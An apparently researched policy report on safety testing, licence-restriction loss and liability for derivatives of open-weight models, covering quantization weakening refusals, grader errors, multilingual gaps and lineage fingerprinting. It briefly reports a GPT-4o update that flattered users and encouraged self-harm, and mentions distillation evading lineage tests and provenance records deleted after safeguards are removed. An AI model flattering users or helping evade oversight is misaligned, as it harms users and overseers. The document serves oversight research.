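*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format. In the formats that keep roughly 5 bits or more per weight, refusal rates moved by less than three points. But in seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of the text held steady. In the worst case, a small Llama model's quality score rose by 8.5 points as its refusal rate fell by 68.

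Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often than the original, while Kaya's standard 4-bit copy of the same model refused more often. The two studies used different prompts and compression methods, and neither tested models much above 7 billion weights. On this evidence, it is reasonable to rely on the original's results for an 8-bit copy and to test each 4-bit copy separately.

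### The same answer can pass or fail

Testing the derivative directly avoids wrongly inferring its behaviour from the original's, but the tester still has to decide what counts as correct behaviour. Refusing to analyse malicious code is an error in a model for security staff, as Hugging Face found when commercial models would not help it investigate a break-in. The same refusal may be correct in a general-purpose model used by anonymous members of the public.

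In a hypothetical test of 100 requests, 60 ask for something harmful in any setting and 40 are questions about drug doses that a clinician needs answered. A clinical model refuses 57 of the 60 and answers all 40. It scores 57% and fails if the standard is to refuse every request, but scores 97% if the standard is what a hospital needs, which is to refuse the harmful requests and answer the dosing questions. A cautious general model that refuses 58 of the 60 and 39 of the 40 scores 97% by the first standard and 59% by the second.

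Even testers who agree on which requests are harmful can disagree on what a safe answer is. If a model declines to give instructions, explains the danger and suggests where to get help, some standards count the answer as safe and others as a failure to refuse. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) combined 1,840 unsafe requests from four sets of prompts. They used one automated grader to check whether the model had complied and another to check whether its answer was harmful. The two graders' results did not match, and the apparent effect of fine-tuning also depended on which set of prompts they used. A certificate that a derivative "passed" would mean little unless it named the test, the grader and the intended use.

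### Languages and automated graders

Testers usually have another AI model grade the answers, since people can't read them all. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that fine-tuning can cause these graders to make errors. They trained models on multiple-choice questions, and some then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used grader, marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. An overseer relying on it would have concluded that the models had become less safe, when they had actually become less capable.

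In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models on 291 harmful requests in each language. Qwen3Guard, an automated grader they had checked against human readers, flagged 5.2% of the original's Korean answers and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's. The Chinese rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, and they detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose about as much when they left all Korean examples out of the training data, so a developer who tests only the languages used in fine-tuning can miss such an increase.

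Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from the two models without knowing which was which. All three found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the grader's. One author, who read many of the same answers, did not detect a rise, although that author's marks matched one outside reader's on 370 of 378 answers. The grader also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless questions, by 5.5 points, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change in style. If style explained all 5.5 points, the rise on harmful requests would shrink from 12.7 points to 7.2.

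When Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the experiment on an IBM model, the grader reported a rise of 21 points in Korean, but only two of four readers detected any rise. The researchers call the rise likely but not established. Their results support treating an automated grader's report as a warning that someone should check. They advise model makers to retest in every language the model will serve, run harmless questions through the same grader, and have a native speaker read a sample blind.

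A larger experiment shows that English-only testing can be badly misleading. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) evaluated 357 models, nearly all fine-tuned on harmless text in one of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, one of Google's Gemma models complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, the versions of that model trained in other languages generally complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, so an English test would have suggested an improvement. This study also relied on an automated grader, which scored English translations of the answers, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

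### What a random sample can show

An overseer with a reliable test could apply it to a random sample of derivatives. Let p be the share of all derivatives that would fail. The chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 derivatives all pass, the failing share could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted 133,812 public descendants of models whose licences carry ethical restrictions, so 1% would be about 1,340 failing models. If 3,000 all pass, the bound drops to 0.1%, or about 134 models.

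Expecting all 300 models to pass is optimistic, because fine-tuning often weakens refusals. If three failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.6%, or nearly 3,500 models. The calculation also assumes that the test catches every bad model. If it missed one in five, there could be up to about 1,670 bad models even after 300 passes, instead of 1,340.

Random sampling works well for estimating how common a fault is, but it can easily miss a single dangerous model. If only one of the 133,812 models could help someone build a weapon, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 2.2% chance of including it.

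The calculation also requires a list from which every derivative has an equal chance of selection, and nobody has one. A hospital, for example, may never publish the model it fine-tunes. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched public models on Hugging Face, and notes that this excludes private repositories, models on people's own servers, files passed on directly, and the Chinese hosting site ModelScope. It could not determine the original model for 6.3% of the entries it found.

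Public models are hard to list too. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) used five groups of search queries to collect 191,375 Hugging Face repositories, and cautions that its figures describe only that collection. Models that match none of the queries are missing from the collection, so even a larger sample drawn from it would not include them.

Poor documentation further limits the choice of derivatives to test. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a figure that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data. Han and Takahashi needed to know how each derivative in their audit was made, so they used a keyword filter and an AI model's scores to find the best-documented ones, then picked among those by hand. This was sensible for their purpose, but the 3/n rule does not apply to models chosen that way.

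### The cost of testing them all

Testing every known descendant would remove the sampling error. Suppose the battery has 12,538 prompts:

12,538 × 133,812 ≈ 1.7 billion prompts

At ten prompts a second, one machine would need a little over five years, and a hundred machines less than three weeks, ignoring the time to download and load each model. A government could afford that, but doing the job well would cost far more. Testing in nine languages and running each prompt three times would bring the total to about 45 billion runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), written for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also calls for repeated rounds of both fine-tuning and testing under a range of settings. It acknowledges that testers must weigh this rigour against the computing required and the environmental impact.

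Human reviewers are in shorter supply than computing power. If people checked 1% of the 1.7 billion answers at a minute each, the work would take about 155 person-years. At the recent rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, the Qwen family alone would also add about 2.4 million prompts daily.

Testing only the most downloaded models would save money. The full battery would take about 560 million prompts for the roughly 44,000 models that account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads, but only 36 million for the 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues labelled, which covered about half of all downloads. However, downloads are a rough guide to use. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the site counts requests for certain files, including those from automated systems. A model that a company downloads once and serves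 to a million people could therefore have fewer recorded downloads than one that a test script fetches every hour.

Testers could also choose prompts to suit a model's declared purpose, such as asking a clinical model about doses and a security model about malicious code. This would avoid penalising useful answers, but it shouldn't replace general tests. The clinical model that Seth and colleagues trained kept its medical exam score while its refusals of harmful requests fell by almost 30 points. Makers can also misstate a purpose or give none. It would make sense for tests to follow the same rule as Toh and Jain's scheme for controlling access to models, in which a declared purpose can lead to stricter treatment but can't exempt a model from the controls its abilities call for.

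Another approach is to require a new test after each significant change. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" whose results would apply only to one release of one model. Anyone who fine-tuned or merged the model would have to run new evaluations and update or replace the card. This gives the work to the person who knows what changed, but a hobbyist may have neither the money nor the inclination to do it. According to the paper, even a safety card can't ensure that safety survives later changes.

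A quick screen could help decide which models need full testing. Kadadekar's screen checks how a model words its refusals, because copies that refused less often than the original also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. It flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous compressed copies for further testing and cleared 23 of the 45 copies examined. Kadadekar set the threshold using those same copies, so it would need to be recalibrated for use elsewhere, and nobody can apply the screen without knowing the original model.

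An overseer could combine these methods by running a 100-prompt screen on all 133,812 descendants and the full battery on 2,875 popular models and 300 chosen at random. This would take about 53 million prompts, or 3% of the number needed to run the full battery on every descendant. The random group would give some idea of how often the screen misses a bad model.

### Corrections that do not reach copies

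Testing is most useful when someone can fix the problems found. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model, which had over three million monthly downloads. OpenAI could publish a corrected version or take down its own download page, but neither step would change the copies people already had.

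Software has a similar problem but better ways to handle it. A program commonly refers to a shared library by name and version, so when the library's developers fix a flaw, the program's maker can switch to the new version, and many programs do this automatically. A fine-tuned model usually contains an altered copy of the original's weights and has no link through which it could receive a correction made to the original.

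When someone merges an adapter into a model, the derivative's weights become W + BA, where W is the original and BA is the change made by fine-tuning. If the developer later fixes the original by adding a change D, the derivative still has W + BA. Its maker could try W + D + BA, but the adapter was trained with the old W, so D may disturb the skill it added or fail to fix the flaw. The maker would have to test the result or repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected original. Anyone who had merged or compressed the derivative would then have to redo that work, so fixing the hobbyist's merge or the laptop copy depends on someone earlier in the lineage updating their model first.

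When a car maker recalls a faulty brake, it knows which serial numbers are affected, and registration records help it find the owners. Recalls still miss some cars, but each repair removes a faulty part from use. A model file has no registered owner, anyone can copy it, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others.

Flawed models can spread widely through other people's work. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that models flagged as vulnerable were referenced in 5,040 code repositories, included in 1,239 applications on Hugging Face, and used to build 419 other models. A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone still runs the model, but someone would have to notice the problem and replace the model in each place.

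Announcing a flaw is also risky, because a prompt that gets past the original model's safeguards may also work on derivatives that nobody has fixed. The original developer might prefer to warn the makers of those derivatives privately first, as software companies often do with security flaws, but it has no way to identify most of them.

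## How use restrictions and records of origin get lost

A developer who finds a flaw in its model usually can't reach the people who built on it. Someone who downloads a merged or compressed version often can't tell which original model it came from or what that model's developer forbade. Many developers put these prohibitions, called use restrictions, in the licence. Because the licence is a text file stored alongside the weights, anyone who copies or changes the model can leave it out.

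### What the licences require

Permissive software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use a work for any purpose, provided they keep the licence text and copyright notice. Meta's licence for Llama, Google's for Gemma and the OpenRAIL family ("open and responsible AI licences") add a list of forbidden uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorted the prohibitions in such licences into 22 clauses and found that almost all the licences prohibited discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

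Other prohibitions are narrower. Google's terms for Gemma rule out sexual chatbots, and Meta's terms for Llama rule out the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. One OpenRAIL licence forbids using the model to give medical advice, so a hospital whose assistant gave such advice could break the licence even if every answer was correct. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) found that people writing their own versions of such licences had added, dropped and reworded clauses, so two models with "responsible" licences may not forbid the same things.

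These licences usually require each maker to pass the restrictions on. Under the OpenRAIL licence described in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares the open project's code-writing model or a modified version must include the same or similar restrictions in their own legal terms and supply documentation at least as good as the original's. Google likewise requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of its agreement.

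The restrictions therefore survive only if every developer in the lineage restates them. Abilities pass on in the weights regardless, so a merged model works just as well if the hobbyist who makes it forgets to include the licence file.

Many lineages have no visible use restriction to lose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to a use policy in their model cards, the pages that describe them, while 61.4% had permissive licences. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the Qwen models' cards and licences don't mention it, and most Qwen models in the sample use Apache 2.0. Qwen now accounts for more than two-thirds of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's count, so research on lost restrictions mostly concerns the families of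 Llama and other restricted models.

### How quickly restrictions disappear

The largest study of this loss is the May 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues. In October 2025, they collected the details of 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face. A program searched each model's tags, card and name for its parent models, and found 1,033,781 links from one model to another. On a sample of 417 repositories, the program scored 94% for identifying the right parents, measured against GPT-5's reading of the same pages.

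A second program searched the licences for phrases such as "must not" close to a named harm such as surveillance or malware. If a repository named a well-known licence without including its text, the program used the standard text. Xu and colleagues checked the program on the site's 200 most common licences, which a person and an AI model had labelled separately, with nine disagreements settled by discussion. It found 81 of the 89 licences with ethical restrictions and wrongly flagged three of the other 111. It may do worse on rare, home-made licences, since the test used only common ones.

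This left 1,916 source models, which had restrictions and no known parent. Xu and colleagues followed their descendants for up to ten generations and measured how many still showed a restriction in their own public files. The share halved about every 1.31 generations, so after h generations it was roughly:

visible share = 2^(−h/1.31)

This gives about 59% after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three. The curve fits the overall data closely (R² = 0.98), although the speed of decline varied between families. The laptop copy in the earlier example was three generations from its original. If that original had been a restricted Llama model, the copy would have about a one-in-five chance of still showing any restriction.

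### When nobody can tell which terms apply

A descendant with no visible restriction might have a clear permissive licence or no licence information at all. To separate these cases, Xu and colleagues put each descendant in one of four audit states:

| Audit state | What the public files show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | Enough evidence to tell whether a restriction applies | A Llama derivative that includes Meta's terms |
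| Inconsistent | A permissive licence on a model whose ancestor's OpenRAIL terms should have carried over | An OpenRAIL derivative labelled MIT |
| Undecidable, missing | No usable licence information for the model itself | A merge with a blank card |
| Undecidable, ambiguous | A licence for the model, but a gap among its ancestors or an unresolved conflict between merged parents | A compressed copy of that merge, labelled MIT |

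An auditor can reach a conclusion about models in the first two states. Their combined share was 38% after one generation, sometimes rose above 50% in the second to fourth, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. The share may have risen early on because many first-generation models are probably quick experiments with blank pages, while the models that other people build on tend to come from more careful makers.

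Xu and colleagues define a "governance horizon" as the first generation at which the auditable share is 20% or less, which puts it at seven generations. The horizon depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to six generations at 30% and one at 40%.

The 38% and the curve's 59% measure different things. The curve counts every route from a restricted source to a descendant, while the audit counts each descendant once. A model with a clear MIT licence can be auditable without showing any restriction, and a model that shows one can still be ambiguous because a parent's licence is missing. A model can also be "decidable" even if its maker broke the rules. Only OpenRAIL terms can make a model count as inconsistent, so a Gemma derivative relabelled MIT could be decidable even though Google requires its agreement to accompany the model.

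Seventh-generation models matter less than first-generation ones, since models two or more derivations from an original had only 7% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample. Most descendants are also within a few generations of their source. An auditor already can't judge 62% of first-generation models.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one site on one date, so they can't say whether the problem is growing. They also measured what the public can see rather than what the law requires. A restriction can still bind someone after its text has disappeared, and a visible one may be unenforceable. The audit left out repositories that require permission to access, whose owners may take more care over terms. It also seems to count licences outside its two categories, such as non-commercial ones, as missing, which would slightly lower the auditable share.

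### Merges, and a comparison with software

A merge can combine parents with incompatible terms. Among 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent, 6.6% of those with mixed parents ended up with a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the number of parents and the size of the lineage, the gap was between 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points. The effect is small, and the two groups still differed in age after the main adjustment, so changing habits on the site could explain part of it. Even the makers in the 4.5% chose a permissive licence when every parent with a known licence was restricted.

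Xu and colleagues also tested whether all open sharing loses its terms like this. On PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, they followed packages that build on software under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes modified versions to keep them open under the same licence. On a scale from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict, the average licence score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth.

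A missing record of origin is probably easier to overlook for a model than for a software package, because a model runs whether or not its page names its parent model. A package refers to its components by name, and may stop working if its maker deletes one of those names.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison supports it only modestly. The comparison measures how strict the licences are for software, but whether restrictions are visible for models. The first step was also at least as steep for software as for models, so the two differ only in later generations.

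### What a hosting site could require

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that Hugging Face could apply to models with missing licence information. Under the first, the model takes the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under the second, it takes its ancestors' terms only if they all agree. The third, mandatory declaration, requires every model to have a stated licence and treats a model as restricted if it has nothing to inherit. The table gives the average horizon, in generations, when the site applies each rule to a given share of those models.

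| Rule | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest ancestor | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 | over 30 |
| Ancestors agree | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | over 30 |
| Mandatory declaration | 7.3 | 8.5 | 19.8 | over 30 |

Rules that make a fine-tuned model inherit its parent's licence fail when the first model in the lineage never had one. Suppose someone uploads model X with no terms and no known parent, and another person fine-tunes it into Y and labels Y as MIT. X has no known parent to inherit terms from, so it remains unlicensed, and this leaves Y's terms ambiguous. Requiring uploaders to declare a licence gives X terms, which also resolves the ambiguity about Y.

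Every rule needs a high rate of enforcement because one remaining gap can make a whole line of descendants ambiguous. If a lineage has three blank records and the site fixes each with a probability of 50%, the chance that it fixes all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. At 75%, the chance is only 42%. The results at 75% therefore varied widely depending on which models the site happened to fix. Under mandatory declaration, the horizon ranged from eight generations to over 30.

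The simulation also makes mandatory declaration look better than it is. It counts X as resolved once X has a label, even though the default label imposes a restriction that nobody wrote. Real makers who had to choose a license from a menu might pick MIT just to get through the form, so the rule would produce complete records more reliably than accurate ones.

### Licence drift and thinner documentation

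When makers do change a licence, they tend to loosen it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences across 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it. The licence changed in 15.0% of pairs. They could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if changes were random. Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licences mostly came early in the order and permissive licences later. Gemma's licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use.

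The 15% is much lower than the loss in the Xu audit, partly because many of these parent models had permissive licences and so had no restrictions to drop. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued. Their data show the direction of the changes but not the motives, and some developers may have left a template's default licence in place.

Model cards also shrink. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, a loss of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording such as "automatically generated", which typically comes from the software used for fine-tuning. That software can record the training settings, but it has no information about what the maker wants the model to refuse. A short card does little harm if it links to a full one, but people who receive only the weights get neither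 the card nor the link.

### Licence loss in applications

Most people use models through applications, where the terms are even harder to find. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into 136,375 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, and checked that each project's code loaded a model. Among projects using a model with a licence written for machine learning, which usually includes use restrictions, only 0.4% kept a licence of that kind.

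Jewitt and colleagues counted 35.5% of the links between a model and a project as breaking the model's licence. Under the European Union's compatibility rules, which were written for ordinary software, the figure was 3.2%. For their own count, they added a rule that an application must include the original terms of a machine-learning licence. That rule is debatable, because a project that fetches Llama from Meta's page when someone runs it arguably never distributes Llama, and its owner can license their own code as they like. The study is therefore better evidence that licence terms get lost than that a third of these projects are unlawful.

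The same research group found that developers also neglect the much simpler conditions of permissive licences. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) report that 95.8% of the models labelled with an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence lacked the required licence text. Even when a model had the full text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of the applications had complete paperwork for their own code.

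Developers evidently know how to include a licence, but few do so for models. Most lost ethical restrictions are therefore probably due to general neglect rather than deliberate rejection. This is mildly encouraging, since better tools can fix neglect. In the 2025 study, developers could have avoided 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence.

### Whether the terms bind anyone

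Even if every copy of a model keeps its use restrictions, they may have no legal force. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American courts may not enforce many of these terms. A developer could try to enforce them through copyright or contract law, but both have gaps.

Copyright would be the stronger basis for use restrictions because it applies even to people who have never dealt with the owner. Copying a protected work requires the owner's permission, which can come with conditions, and anyone who breaks those conditions may be infringing. American courts have enforced open-source software licences in this way. But American copyright law requires a human author, and a model's weights are produced by an automated process. Weights are also arguably functional, like a procedure, and copyright doesn't protect procedures.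 If copyright doesn't cover the weights, there may be nothing to license.

Other countries may reach the same result. In *Can a derivative of non-open-source AI be considered Open Source AI?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant wrote that Japan recognises no copyright in weights, which leaves only contracts. Another pointed out that anyone could escape a licence if a tiny amount of fine-tuning were enough to create a legally independent model. These are forum opinions, but courts would have to decide how much fine-tuning, if any, makes a model legally independent.

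A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose Ana accepts Meta's terms to download Llama, fine-tunes it and posts the result without including the terms. Ben compresses her version, and Chloe uses Ben's copy to run a scam. Meta has no contract with Chloe. Ana may have broken her promise to Meta to pass the terms on, but she may be hard to find, and Meta's losses may be hard to prove.

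American courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. An influential 1996 decision in Chicago allowed it, while the federal appeals court in New York has been more willing to reject such claims. Henderson and Lemley think some narrow responsible-use terms might be enforceable, but they are more doubtful about terms that stop people from building competing models.

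A separate use policy is even harder to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* points out that American courts are sceptical of terms that a page merely links to. Apache 2.0 also gives users broad rights without requiring them to accept any other terms. Alibaba would therefore struggle to enforce its Qwen policy against someone who received the model under Apache 2.0 and never saw the policy.

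As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms. Licences for image generators would generally forbid fake sexual images of real people, but San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued websites for making them. In 2023 Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are unlawful than leave it to companies' terms.

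Licences can still be useful without a lawsuit. A hosting site can cite a licence as a reason for removing a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. A company with lawyers may also obey terms it could probably defeat in court, because a dispute would cost more than choosing another model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reasonably concludes that responsible-AI licences help to express expectations but can't control later harms on their own.

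### Llama in Chinese military research

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build a tool called ChatBIT for military intelligence work. Meta's use policy for Llama forbids military uses. The company said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take the model back.

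In this case, the model's origin was on record and the restriction was clear. The researchers had named Llama in a published paper, which is how outsiders learned of the project. Better labels would have made no difference, because to enforce the restriction Meta would probably have had to persuade a Chinese court to apply an American company's terms to Chinese military researchers.

A few days later Meta announced that American government agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security. A developer can change a restriction, or grant exceptions to it, after thousands of people have copied the old wording. The licence of a derivative model may therefore repeat terms that the original developer no longer applies to everyone.

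### Working out a model's ancestry from the model itself

When a model's label is missing or false, an investigator can look for signs in the model itself of which model it was derived from. One such sign is a watermark, a hidden mark that the developer trains into the original model before release. Fine-tuning can damage the mark, and so can pruning, which deletes some of the weights.

Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged. The investigator finds inputs that produce distinctive responses from the original model, then checks whether the suspect model responds the same way. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, tested a fingerprinting method called IPGuard on image classifiers that had been fine-tuned several times. On one family of classifiers, it identified 16% to 20% of true descendants and wrongly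 flagged 11% to 15% of unrelated models, so it was little better than guessing. IPGuard relies on borderline images, and training on a new task changes how a model classifies them.

An investigator who can only send prompts to the suspect model can compare its answers statistically with those of the claimed parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends many varied prompts to both models and counts how often their answers agree. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the test measures how often that happens too. It reports that the suspect is derived from the claimed parent only if the two agree more often than chance would explain.

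Shang and colleagues get more information by using the weights. Their test starts from the idea that whatever the child kept, plus whatever fine-tuning changed, should add up to the parent. If P is the parent's weights, C the child's and S the parent's own starting point before its training, they build a third model with the weights:

D = S + P − C

They then put 300 questions to all three models, collect five answers to each, and convert the answers into lists of numbers. A small network, trained on pairs with a known relationship, combines the results for C and D and scores how closely they match P's, with a high score indicating descent.

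For the Llama family, the test detected 97% of true descendants and wrongly flagged 2% of unrelated models. The rates were 99% and 1% for a small Qwen family, and similar for four other families. An older method that used only the weights detected about 80% of descendants and wrongly flagged 21% to 33% of unrelated models. The newer test's results are strong, but the Llama set contained only 27 models and the Qwen set 51.

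Even a 2% false-positive rate produces many false matches in a large search. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 unlabelled models, of which 100 come from Llama. The test would correctly flag 97 of them but also wrongly flag about 198 others, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would not come from Llama. The test is better suited to checking a particular suspicion, such as whether a company really trained a model from scratch as it claims, than to searching a whole site.

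The signal also fades with each generation. In one set of image classifiers, typical scores were about 0.85 for a parent and child, 0.55 across two generations and 0.4 across three, while unrelated models scored below 0.2. Heavy pruning hides the ancestry of language models too, though it also makes them much less useful.

Distillation is a more practical way to avoid detection. A person trains a new model on the old one's answers, so the new model learns to behave like the old one without copying its weights. In a test on image classifiers, distillation cut the detection rate from 99% to 76% for the best copy and 36% for the worst.

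A lineage test could show that a model came from Llama, but to settle a licensing dispute, an investigator would also need to know which version of Meta's terms applied and how the model had been used.

### Signed records

Makers could instead record a model's ancestry when they create it. Software companies already use standard lists of a program's components, with the source and licence of each. Jewitt and colleagues note that two of the main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI models. These formats have a place for the information, but someone has to fill it in correctly.

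A digital signature makes such a record hard to alter. The maker runs the weights file through a program that produces a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The record contains this hash, the parent model's hash, the licence and a description of the change, and the maker signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that it belongs to that file. A reader could follow the parents' hashes back to the original model.

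In practice, this check avoids the statistical errors of a lineage test. But a signature only proves who made a statement, and the statement can be false. A maker can discard the record, name the wrong parent or present a derivative as an original. An investigator could easily check some claims by repeating a merge or compression from the recorded instructions and comparing the hashes. Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly, but a lineage test could help expose false claims about it.

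Xu and colleagues favour signed records, along with registries in which the hosting site itself would record each model's parents and inherited restrictions. They describe the technology as immature and don't know how far it would extend the horizon. It would be easiest to start with the software people use to fine-tune, merge and compress models. This software already writes part of many model cards, and it could record the parent's hash and licence at the same time. That would help the health company and the person who compresses its model for laptops, who have no reason to hide where the model came from. Someone who publishes a model with its safeguards removed could still delete the record before uploading the model.

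## Who is legally answerable for a derivative

Missing records matter most after a derivative has hurt someone, because the injured person needs someone to hold responsible. Suppose a lab outside Europe releases a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model. Tomás, a hobbyist, fine-tunes it on conversations from health forums to make it sound warmer. Ines merges his version with a role-play model and posts the result. A German company builds a paid app on Ines's merge to answer questions about medicines. Petra, a customer, asks whether she can take two cold remedies together, and the app's answer is yes. Both remedies contain paracetamol, and a few days later she is in hospital with liver damage.

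Nobody in this chain wanted to hurt Petra, and nobody knew how the finished app would answer her. Who has to answer for it depends on the law:

| Law | Who is most likely to be answerable | What Petra must prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company for its app, the lab for its original model | Nothing, but the Act gives her no compensation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The company, and the lab if its model already had the defect | A defect, an injury and a link between them |
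| California and New York laws on frontier AI | At most the lab, if it also trains far larger models | Nothing, because only the state can bring a case |
| US negligence law | Anyone who failed to take reasonable care | A duty of care, a breach of it, causation and harm |

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places most duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

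The lab is the provider of its own model. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act has no test for when this happens, so the European Commission (2025) proposed one in its guidelines. Someone who changes another party's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

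Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the lab trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and Tomás fine-tuned it on 10 million:

original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

guide value: one third of that = 2.1 × 10²⁴

Tomás's fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

Tomás trained on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels. To reach the guide value, he would need 500,000 times as much, or 5 trillion tokens, which is a third of the lab's own training text. Ines did no training, so her merge counts as zero on this measure, however much it changed the model's behavior.

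A modifier who can't know or estimate the original model's training computation uses a fallback value of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The lab's model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so Tomás's fallback would normally be 3.3 × 10²² operations, or about 79 billion tokens. Although this is 63 times stricter than the ordinary guide value, he would still be nearly 8,000 times below the fallback.

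The Commission expects few modifiers to qualify at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that a modification this large will probably change a model significantly. Much smaller modifications can do so too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The think tank CERRE (2025) warns that computing thresholds may become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning and distillation improve.

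Anyone who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification and its new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier would also take on the systemic-risk duties for the new model. It is unclear whether repeated small changes count together toward the threshold. The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total of their changes in case they do.

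### Responsibility below the threshold

Neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must keep the documentation up to date for a derivative below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the modifier has no duty to tell the original provider about the change, so the lab could have to document Tomás's version without knowing that it exists.

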